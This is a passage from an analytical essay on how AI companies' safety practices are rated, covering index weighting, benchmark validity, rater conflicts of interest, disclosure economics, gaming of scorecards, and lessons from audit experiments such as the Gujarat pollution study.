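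Most of the index's ranking is more robust than this. If every indicator had equal weight, Information Sharing, which has ten indicators, would rise from 17% of the total to 27%, and each domain with four indicators would fall to 11%. Judging by the published letter grades, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might change places. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic only in Risk Assessment, which would have to make up about two thirds of the total for OpenAI to rank first. This is consistent with Berg and his co-authors' finding that weights cause little of the disagreement between raters.

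Averaging the scores is also a choice, and it lets a company offset weak testing with good publications. That may suit a measure of openness, but it is odd for a measure of safety. Excellent customer information does not make a poorly maintained airline safer. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre discuss multiplying scores instead, which makes a very low score in one area much harder to offset. Meta's F for Existential Safety would then lower its overall score far more. But grades in that domain are low across the industry, so multiplying would bring almost every company's score down and might make the ranking less informative.

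### Safety tests that measure something else

Benchmarks can lack discriminant validity, even though they seem to avoid some of these problems by testing the model itself. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides a model's capability. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one score, then correlated these scores across dozens of models with the results on each safety benchmark.

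Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with how capable the models were. A more capable model would do better on these benchmarks even if its developer had done no additional safety work, and the developer could then present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. Other benchmarks didn't have this problem. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

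The study's models are now old, so its exact figures are of little use for judging current ones. Its method is still useful because a rater can run the same check on any new benchmark, but there is little sign that this has become routine. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate AI agents, found that the field still pays limited attention to whether its tests measure what they are meant to.

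The AI Safety Index bases part of its Current Harms grade on benchmarks, but the grade evidently measures something besides capability. If it mostly tracked capability, the developers of the most capable models should do best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the top grades, but xAI, which Wan and colleagues also place at the technical frontier, got an F in December and again in July, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai did better both times. The benchmarks themselves could still mostly track capability, since the reviewers' views on privacy, watermarks and incidents may explain the difference.

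The tests that developers run themselves have a similar problem. A reviewer for the Summer 2025 index complained that companies usually don't explain how a test relates to the risk it is supposed to assess. A rater who gives credit for running such a test relies on the company's unexplained assumption that it measures the risk.

### Who does the rating

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. It doesn't mean that they favoured G42, since a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria would be expected to meet more of them. SaferAI would presumably say that its advice made the framework better. But SaferAI also has a reason to want its advice to look effective, and neither of the other two ratings covers G42, so there is no independent score to compare.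 The simplest remedy would be for someone outside SaferAI to score G42's framework.

Stanford's 2025 transparency index had a smaller conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its leaders, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised all scores by then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Google's score fell by six points in that edition, so there is no sign that it benefited.

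The Future of Life Institute rates AI companies on safety and also campaigns on the issue. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Endorsing this statement is now one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

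The survey indicator is easy to defend because answers give the public information. The statement indicator is harder to defend, since a company might decline to sign because it doesn't care about the risk, or because it thinks a ban would be unenforceable or would help less careful competitors. Jacobs and Wallach recommend treating such disputes openly as disputes about values, since people who understand a concept differently will never agree on how to measure it. Giving credit for one side of the dispute makes the score partly a measure of agreement with the rater.

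If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the statement would add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That would still be enough to move OpenAI from 2.28 to 2.35, raising its grade from a C to a C+. If none of the companies endorses the statement, the indicator lowers every score slightly without changing the ranking.

Campaigning also gives the institute a reason to prefer low grades, because bad results support its case for regulation. Using outside reviewers helps guard against this, though the institute chooses them. An industry body would have the opposite incentive and would probably be less willing to publish an F. Complete independence may be unrealistic in a small field where most experts have worked with, advised or campaigned against a company. Raters can at least disclose these ties next to the scores they might affect.

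### Whether scores predict what happens later

The most important test would be whether companies with high scores go on to cause less harm. No published study seems to have linked any of these ratings to later incidents, and such a study would be hard to do well.

With only nine companies to compare, a rank correlation between ratings and incidents has to reach about 0.70 before researchers would normally rule out chance. Serious incidents are also rare, and companies differ enormously in how many people use their models. The institute notes that families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they blame on chatbots. These companies came second and third in its July ranking, but they have a great many users, so the lawsuits don't show that the ranking is wrong. A researcher would have to compare incidents per user or per conversation, but the transparency index found that no company publishes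 detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

Incident records also depend on companies' honesty. A company that looks for problems and reports them will have a worse record than one that doesn't, so a good rating might even predict more reported incidents. Since July 2026, the AI Safety Index has counted past incidents as an indicator. Jacobs and Wallach's definition of predictive validity excludes facts that already went into the score, so anyone testing the index would have to remove that indicator or use only incidents that happened after the rating.

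Researchers could already run a more modest test by following each of the 780 scored passages through later versions of the frameworks and counting how many survived. SaferAI's scores are meant to show how firmly a company has committed itself, so firmer commitments should last longer or at least be broken less often. The first result would be discouraging, because Anthropic's framework got the highest score and Anthropic has since removed its promise to pause.

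## Why a rated company hides, reveals or distorts

A company that knows it will be rated can publish its evidence, withhold it, or change what the rater sees. Economists have worked out which choice is most advantageous, mostly for ordinary sellers, employees and students. Their answers depend heavily on a few assumptions, not all of which hold for AI developers.

### Why silence should unravel

In theory, a seller who can prove what he knows gains nothing by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven"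 and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

Suppose AI companies' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company can publish proof of its own score. If none of them did, readers would assume every company was at the average of 50, so any company above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the silent companies were below 50 and put them at 25, which would give those between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. In this process, which economists call unravelling, readers' estimate of the silent companies keeps halving until only the very worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

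Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport it. AI developers leave many questions blank, so at least one of the assumptions behind unravelling must fail. If unravelling worked perfectly, a law against lying would be enough to make companies disclose, without disclosure requirements or questionnaires.

One assumption is that publishing does a company no harm. Suppose instead that it harms a company as much as losing 10 points of its rating would, because it takes staff time or helps competitors. If quality is spread evenly, companies below 20 will then stay silent. Readers will assume a silent company rates 10, the average for that group, so a company at exactly 20 would gain 10 points by publishing and lose the equivalent of 10. With this even spread, the cut-off is always twice the harm, measured in points.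 Publishing can do AI developers real harm, because details about how they protect their models could help a thief, and a firm promise can expose them to fines.

Readers must also be able to check what a company publishes. Grossman contrasts a claim about a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Meta's description of its whistleblowing policy as comprehensive is closer to the doctor's claim. Where checking is too hard, Grossman suggests a warranty. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that he expects them. Warranties work less well for the severe risks that safety frameworks address, because a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

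Unravelling also requires readers who assume the worst when a company stays silent. Not even all of the Future of Life Institute's experts did this when they graded companies on whistleblowing. The next section covers laboratory experiments that test how sceptical ordinary readers are.

Finally, readers must know that the company has the evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that his main result depends on this, since his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, such as seven results out of ten. The salesman reports the seven best, and the buyer assumes that the other three are no better than the worst of the seven. Someone reading a system card could draw the same conclusion about missing tests, but only if she knew that the developer had run ten.

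### When a company may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. The unravelling argument predicts that they would release it. Dye's explanation was that some managers may have no information, and outsiders can't tell them from managers who are hiding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes this as a second layer of uncertainty, in which outsiders are unsure what the sender knows as well as what the facts are, and finds that unravelling then fails.

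The outcome in the example changes if each company has a 25% chance of having no evidence, regardless of its quality. Quality is still spread evenly from 0 to 100. Companies with good evidence publish it, while those with bad evidence stay silent and hope readers assume they have none.

To find the cut-off between the two, let *p* be the chance of having no evidence and *t* the cut-off. The silent companies are a mixture. A share *p* of all companies has no evidence, and their average quality is 50. Another share, (1 − *p*) × *t*/100, has evidence below the cut-off, and their average is *t*/2. The average quality of a silent company is therefore:

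[50p + (1 − p)(t/100)(t/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(t/100)]

Sensible readers give silence this score. A company exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so the expression has to equal *t*. Writing *s* for *t*/100 and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)s² + 2ps − p = 0

Its positive solution is *s* = (√p − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to:

t = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

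With *p* at 25%, √p is 0.5 and the cut-off is 33.3. A quarter of all companies are silent because they have no evidence, and another quarter (a third of the remaining 75%) because their evidence falls below the cut-off. So half of all companies stay silent, and half of those are hiding bad evidence.

Readers in this example can't tell companies hiding bad evidence from companies with no evidence, even though nobody lies and the readers reason correctly. Both groups get 33.3, so a company with a true quality of 10 gains at the expense of the companies with no evidence, whose quality is 50 on average.

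Under this formula, the share of companies that stay silent is exactly √p, and the share of silent companies that are hiding something is 1 − √p. If only 1% of companies have no evidence, the cut-off falls to about 9 and only a tenth of companies stay silent, but nine out of ten of those are hiding bad results. As evidence becomes more common, fewer companies stay silent, and a larger share of those that do are hiding something. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: for any given cut-off, the more likely a sender is to have information, the more likely its silence is to mean concealment.

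A rater can therefore discourage hiding without seeing any results, by making it harder for a developer to claim that no evidence exists. A rule that every developer must run a certain test before release would do this, even if the developer could keep the result private. A list of the tests each developer has run would have the same effect.

### How to score a blank

We can use the same example to compare rules for scoring silence, such as the zero that Stanford's transparency index gives. Suppose the rater announces a score for silence in advance and gives each company that publishes a score equal to its true quality. The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error.

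| Score for silence | Companies that publish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5% | 23 points |
| 33.3 | 50% | 19 points |
| 0 | 75% | 29 points |

Scoring silence as zero removes the motive to hide, because even a company with terrible evidence does at least as well by publishing it. But the quarter of companies with nothing to publish also get zero, although their average quality is 50. The ratings therefore become less accurate overall, even though readers see far more evidence. Giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt, with a score of 50, rewards hiding. A score of 33.3 produces the smallest error, and it is the score sensible readers would have given silence anyway.

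This example makes scoring missing evidence as zero look worse than it is, because it treats a lack of evidence as bad luck. A developer usually has no test result because it didn't run the test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) lets the sender (here, the developer) choose whether to gather evidence. In its worked example, the sender does so only if gathering evidence costs fairly little and the cost of certifying it is moderate. If a company can get a good enough score without disclosing anything, it may prefer not to test. A zero removes that incentive, and for a safety rating it may also be fair, since failing to test a powerful model is bad practice in itself.

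A zero is much less fair when a careful company could have nothing to report. A company with no serious incidents can't publish an account of how it handled them, and one whose models don't produce images can't show how it marks them. Raters can first ask whether the evidence exists and score that answer separately. A company that wanted to hide a bad result would then have to claim falsely that it never ran the test, and former employees or outside testers could contradict it. But this only works if an honest "no" scores better than a blank, and Z.ai's admission about outside testing brought it no visible benefit.

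### Effort moves to what gets measured

Even a company that hides nothing may respond to a rating by working on the wrong things. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

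The argument depends on whether one task takes time from the other. When the measurement is exact, the best reward for the measured task in their model is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose documentation is worth 2 to the public per unit of effort, and unmeasured work watching a model for problems after release is worth 5. If an hour on documents takes 12 minutes from monitoring, *d* is 0.2 and the best reward is 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, half what documentation is worth. If it takes 30 minutes, *d* is 0.5 and the best reward is 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, so the public would be better off if nobody gave points for documentation at all.

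In an example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a customer can measure whether a home builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he pays no attention to detail. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. This depends on their assumption that people willingly do some work without a bonus. If a builder took care only when paid extra for it, a fixed fee wouldn't produce any.

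How far this applies to AI developers depends on *d*, which nobody has measured. The same safety staff may well run the tests, write the system card and answer the surveys, in which case an extra questionnaire takes time from testing. But testing and reporting can also support each other. Organisations that completed the OECD's questionnaire reported better internal coordination, and a company can't publish test results without testing. When the tasks support each other, *d* is negative, and the reward for a document should be higher than the document's own value. A company may also respond to a bad grade by hiring more people, so that neither task takes time from the other.

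As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could have one team for publications and another for monitoring, so that pressure for a better score falls mainly on the publications team. A rater can't organise a company this way, but it can avoid asking for the same information in several slightly different formats.

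### How much weight to give what companies can fake

Raters often have to use indicators that companies can manipulate. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) worked out how much weight such an indicator should get. Their examples include websites that adjust their text to rank higher in search results and sellers who buy fake reviews.

Suppose each company has a true quality *q* and a gaming ability *g*. The two are independent, both have a variance of 1, and both are measured from their averages, so a company with a *g* of zero games as much as the typical company. The rater sees only an indicator *x*, such as how impressive a framework reads, and gives a rating of βx, where β is the weight. Companies game more when the indicator counts for more, so the rater sees:

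x = q + βg

The rating is then βq + β²g, and it misses the true quality by (β − 1)q + β²g. Since *q* and *g* are independent with variance 1, the average squared error is:

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving the indicator too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. With a weight of zero, every company gets the average rating and the error is 1.00. A naive rater who takes the indicator at face value uses a weight of 1, and the error is also 1.00, so the rating is no more accurate than giving every company the average.

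A rater who notices this will use the new data to correct the weight. For a given amount of gaming, the most accurate weight is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the old weight that companies were responding to. Starting from 1, the rater would cut the weight to 0.5. Companies would then game less, which would make the indicator more trustworthy, so the next weight would be 0.8, then about 0.61, then 0.73. The weight settles at about 0.68, where the rater has no reason to change it again. The error there is 0.32, less than a third of the naive rater's.

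A rater who can commit to a weight in advance does slightly better by choosing 0.59, which lowers the error to 0.29. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data at the existing level of gaming, so a small cut from there barely reduces accuracy. But the cut also reduces gaming straight away, which improves the data. At 0.59, gaming accounts for 0.26 of the error, down from 0.32, and deliberately underusing the indicator adds only 0.03.

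| Weight β | What the rater does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the indicator | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting until nothing changes | 0.32 |
| 1 | Takes the indicator at face value | 1.00 |

In this case, most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all, and commitment adds little. Commitment can help much more when the worst companies are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik find extreme cases where the adjusting rater does hardly better than no rating and the committed rater gets close to the truth. They think such a link is plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Among AI developers, the link could run in either direction, because a rich company can afford both good safety staff and good writers, but a careless one may have the most reason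 to polish its documents.

The weight should fall as gaming gets easier. In this example, the best weight would drop from 0.59 to about 0.42 if companies could game twice as much for the same weight, and rise to about 0.77 if they could game half as much. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise putting relatively more weight on whatever is hard to manipulate. A credit score, for example, might rely more on the length of someone's credit history than on how much of their credit they currently use. A safety scorecard would give less weight to whether a framework uses "may" or "will", and more to things outsiders can observe, such as whether a company still offers the version of a model that it tested.

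A deliberately low weight is hard to stick to. Once companies respond to 0.59 by gaming less, the indicator becomes more informative, and the most accurate weight for that year's data is 0.74. A rater who switches to that weight brings the gaming back. Publishing the weights before collecting evidence would help a rater keep to the lower one. An expert panel that weighs the indicators as it sees fit can't commit to weights in advance, so the discretion that helps it notice a bad exception clause is a drawback here.

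Readers can also undo a rater's commitment to its weights. If a scorecard publishes the separate scores behind its total, an investor can give the framework score more weight than the rater did. Frankel and Kartik see the same problem in college admissions, where a college that ignores useful test results is at a disadvantage against its competitors. They cite Ian Ball's work on an intermediary who combines several indicators into one number but can't control how others use it. A scorecard's makers are in a similar position.

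Companies also differ in how well they can game a rating. If every company exaggerated by the same amount, the rater could subtract that amount and lose no information. Because they don't, the rater can't tell whether a good framework comes from a careful company or from one with a talented policy team.

### When a score brings out real work

Frankel and Kartik mostly treat a company's reaction to being rated as waste. But a company might react by improving, and a lower weight would discourage that too. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a scoring rule can encourage real effort.

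Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. (Their general model also allows each extra hour to add less than the one before.) For either piece of work considered separately, cheating adds more points per hour than studying.

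The teacher can still get the student to study by balancing the weights of the two pieces. If each counts for half the grade, an hour of studying is worth 2 points and an hour of either kind of cheating only 1.5. Any weight for the test between one third and two thirds works. Outside that range, the student does better by cheating on whichever piece counts for more.

The student's choice depends on how long studying and cheating take to earn the same marks. Matching an hour of studying would take 40 minutes on each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating added 5 points an hour, it would take only 24 minutes on each, or 48 in total. The student could then get the same marks by cheating and have 12 minutes left over, and no choice of weights could prevent this. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that never punishes a better result can bring out the desired effort, a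 weighted sum can too. So when every weighted sum fails, every other such rule fails as well, and the teacher has to change what gets measured.

On a safety scorecard, real practice tends to improve several indicators at once, whereas a company has to fake each one separately. A developer that has really tested its safeguards can publish the results and the code for repeating the tests with little extra work. One that hasn't would have to invent both and make them match. Scoring the results and code together favours the honest developer more than scoring either alone.

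But many indicators on current scorecards are passages of text, and one good writer can improve a framework, a whistleblowing policy and a survey answer in the same week. Faking these indicators takes so little effort that no set of weights would make a company prefer the real work. Gaming SaferAI's detailed criteria would take a lot of rewriting, but still far less work than building what the text describes. To make the real work the better choice, a scorecard would need other kinds of indicators, such as records of how a company handled particular reports.

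### How well AI developers fit these models

The small number of AI developers helps unravelling in one way. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar disclosures after Citibank revealed how much of its Third World lending was in default. One likely reason is that once one bank publishes such a figure, investors realise the others must have one too. In Dye's earlier model, this means *p* falls for the whole industry. If one leading AI developer publishes the results of a new safety test, its competitors will find it harder to pass off their silence as a lack of evidence.

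Unravelling is also weaker when few companies are rated. It begins with the best company, which publishes to stand out from the average. A company that cares mainly about its rank has less reason to do this once it is clearly first. Anthropic led the July AI Safety Index by 0.38 points and could probably have disclosed somewhat less and stayed first. If the leader discloses nothing on a subject, readers have less reason to suspect other companies that do the same.

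Nobody can calculate the right weights from nine companies, either. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the rater needs to know how the indicator relates to true quality, and nobody has an independent measure of AI developers' safety practice. The model supports giving less weight to what is easy to fake, but a figure like 0.59 applies only to the example.

Raters score the same companies repeatedly, whereas Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again. He chose that case because it gives a seller the most to gain from hiding. Repeated scoring should strengthen the incentive to be honest, because a company caught hiding something suffers for it in later editions. It also makes it easier to interpret a company's decision to stop disclosing something. When AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on, readers could reasonably assume that it still tracked the amount.

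However, a cautious company may never start publishing results, because it can foresee that publishing a good one this year would make it awkward to withhold a bad one next year. Repeated scoring also teaches companies which passages earn points. If raters respond by adjusting their weights after every edition, they get more gaming than necessary, as Frankel and Kartik's adjusting rater does.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the indicators are public, as do Frankel and Kartik, and for AI developers they mostly are. SaferAI even publishes a suggested improvement for each score. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider secrecy an unreliable way to prevent gaming, because people can work out much of a rule from its results and insiders gain an advantage over everyone else. That advantage would be hard to avoid in a field where SaferAI has advised one of the companies it rates. Secrecy also prevents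 companies from using the rule as a guide to improvement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to people who only partly understand how the rule works, and who want to pass rather than score as high as possible. The second assumption may describe some AI developers well. A company that wants to avoid the headline "F" has a reason to work until it reaches a D-, and much less reason to continue.

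## What experiments show about silence and paid auditors

Unravelling requires people to assume the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether they do in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*

### A secret number

Students played in pairs, one as the sender and the other as the receiver. The sender saw a secret whole number from one to five and could either show it to the receiver or say nothing, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was. The sender earned more the higher the guess was, regardless of the actual number. The sender was like a company that wants a good rating, and the receiver was like a reader who wants an accurate one.

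With complete unravelling, every sender with a two or more would show her number, and receivers would treat silence as a one.

In the laboratory, unravelling stopped partway. Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence. When the researchers asked both sides what they expected, senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. The receivers' guesses were in line with their own stated beliefs, so they probably weren't just being careless or kind. Many seem to have believed that silent senders had better numbers than they actually had.

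Senders can benefit from hiding low numbers if receivers are even a little too optimistic about silence. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent. Senders with a one or a two then do better by hiding, and those with a three or more do better by revealing. The silent senders' average is 1.5, so receivers overrate them by one point on average. A sender who hides a two has correctly predicted how receivers will react.

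The experiment also rules out the explanation from Dye's model, in which silent companies benefit because some of them may have no evidence. Everyone in the experiment knew that the sender had a number. Real readers may be too trusting, and they also can't tell whether a developer ran the test.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback". Receivers who keep learning what silent senders were hiding can correct their guesses, but readers of AI safety ratings rarely get that feedback. Anthropic and Meta left blank a question about which parts of their safety frameworks were unfinished, and nobody published the answers afterwards.

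A 2015 World Economic Forum article suggested a cheaper remedy, showing people how often senders of each quality disclose. The researchers' 2018 working paper found no significant effect. The remedy would also be hard to try with AI developers, because someone would first have to know how good the silent companies' practices were.

### How far the laboratory result carries

The game shows that people can fail to draw the right conclusion from silence even when the rules are simple and money depends on it. It doesn't measure how large the error is for AI ratings. Students guessing a number have less experience than a professor who grades companies or an investor who reads disclosures for a living. But the students had an easier task, because they could see that the sender had said nothing, whereas nothing in a hundred-page system card shows that a test is missing.

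Besides revealing or hiding a number, AI developers can publish only their better results or answer vaguely, as Google DeepMind did when it wrote that it "aims" to notify governments. Later experiments come closer to these cases. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann's *Spin doctors* (2021) is about vague disclosure, and Degan, Li and Xie (2023) studied how people persuade others by choosing which evidence to disclose.

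Outside the laboratory, organizations that don't disclose their ratings aren't always the worst performers. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), run by Columbia Law School, describes two field studies. Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Benjamin Bederson and others found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated restaurants did so to stand out from the rest.

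A famous business school can stay silent because applicants already know it is good, so a reader who took every silence as a bad sign would misjudge it. This is probably less of a worry with AI developers, because outsiders have little other evidence about their safety practices. They can't infer from a company's reputation for building excellent models whether it tests them properly.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

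A company that doesn't want to stay silent can hire someone to vouch for it. Readers must then decide whether to believe someone the company chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose his certificate. But the factory chose the auditor and paid him, so he had a good reason to become known as lenient.

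Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the main type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements for what they were paid. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and the regulator mostly gave the reports only a formal review.

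The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for new rules that lasted two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
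- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which readings the engineers would check.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors closest to the engineers' readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of factories under the old rules. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

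| | According to auditors | According to engineers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' were, so on balance the auditors' reports omitted roughly two thirds of the violations. Under the new rules, they omitted about one in seven.

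Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously low. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything.

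Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so bad auditors weren't the main problem. When the researchers compare each firm's reports directly with the engineers' readings, the difference between the two sets of rules is still in the expected direction, but chance could explain it.

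### Did the factories get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The drop in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, most of which stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for pollution slightly above the limit, but usually did so for pollution more than ten times the limit. Factories seem to have cut pollution when honest reports put them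 at risk of these penalties.

The size of the improvement depends on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They have good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, since the factories that produced them had bad records and also did badly on other pollutants. Still, it is safer to conclude that the new rules reduced pollution than to rely on the exact figure.

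The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they had incomplete figures for what the factories spent on cleanup.

In any given year, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group failed to submit an audit report, and the reform didn't clearly change this. The researchers suspect that under the old rules, especially dirty factories avoided submitting one. A scorecard that made its audits stricter but left them voluntary might therefore miss the companies that most need checking.

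### Which change did the work

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of it. The researchers had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. If an auditor still depends on factories for future work, he has a reason to be lenient even when his readings are re-measured. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor won't measure either.

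Paying auditors for accuracy began only in the second year, so there is some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the new pay started. The factories were getting cleaner over the two years, so the jump probably means that auditors became more honest.

But nobody randomised the timing. At the start of the second year, the researchers also reassigned the auditors, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27. Some of the jump could be due to the new firms.

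The evidence on re-measurement is thinner. Late in the study, when the engineers began visiting factories under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a client checked reported more accurately at those factories, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too. The researchers argue that auditors would have taken higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody had checked their work, but they didn't test this.

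Someone designing audits of AI developers therefore can't expect false reports to fall by 80% if they adopt only the cheapest item on the list. Paying testers from a common fund, for example, might achieve little if the developer still chose the testers and nobody repeated their tests.

### From factories to AI developers

The conflict of interest is similar. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and both it and OpenAI have the final say over what their own documents report about the results. That doesn't prove their testers skew the findings as Gujarat's auditors did. An AI tester with a public reputation may have more to lose than a small audit firm that sells cheap reports, and Duflo and colleagues think reputation can work better in markets with few firms. But they add that even in very concentrated audit markets in the United States, reporting hasn't been reliably honest without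 regulatory oversight.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI developers. An engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same pollutant at the same outlet by the same method. Some AI tests can be repeated this way, if the second tester gets the same version of the model and the same access. But no instrument measures whether a company would delay a release or protect a whistleblower. If two auditors disagreed about that, neither answer could be treated as the correct one when calculating the other auditor's pay.

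Gujarat also had a regulator that factories feared. In the year before the study, the regulator cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them at least once. An honest audit could therefore cost a factory a lot of money. A worse grade on a voluntary scorecard causes an AI developer some embarrassment and perhaps loses it a few customers, so more accurate ratings might change its behaviour much less.

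Neither experiment involved AI developers, and there are too few developers to repeat the Gujarat design with them. If a researcher split nine companies at random into groups of four and five, one unusual company could decide the result. It would be much easier to run a randomised experiment on scorecard readers. A researcher could show several hundred people the same scorecard, with a missing answer left blank for some, shown as a zero for others and marked "declined to answer" for the rest, and ask each person how safe the company's practices were. This wouldn't need the companies' cooperation, and it would give raters direct evidence on how to present missing answers.

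## What happened when other industries were rated

Defence contractors, nursing homes, surgeons and national governments have been rated for years. In several cases, someone later found better evidence and could check how accurate a score was. How they found that evidence matters as much as the size of the error, because anyone checking the ratings of AI developers would need a similar opportunity.

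### Contractors that score their own cybersecurity

Companies that handle sensitive information for the US Department of Defense must meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each contractor scores itself and enters the result in a government database. The score starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A company that met none would score −203.

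MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. In 2025 it admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million.

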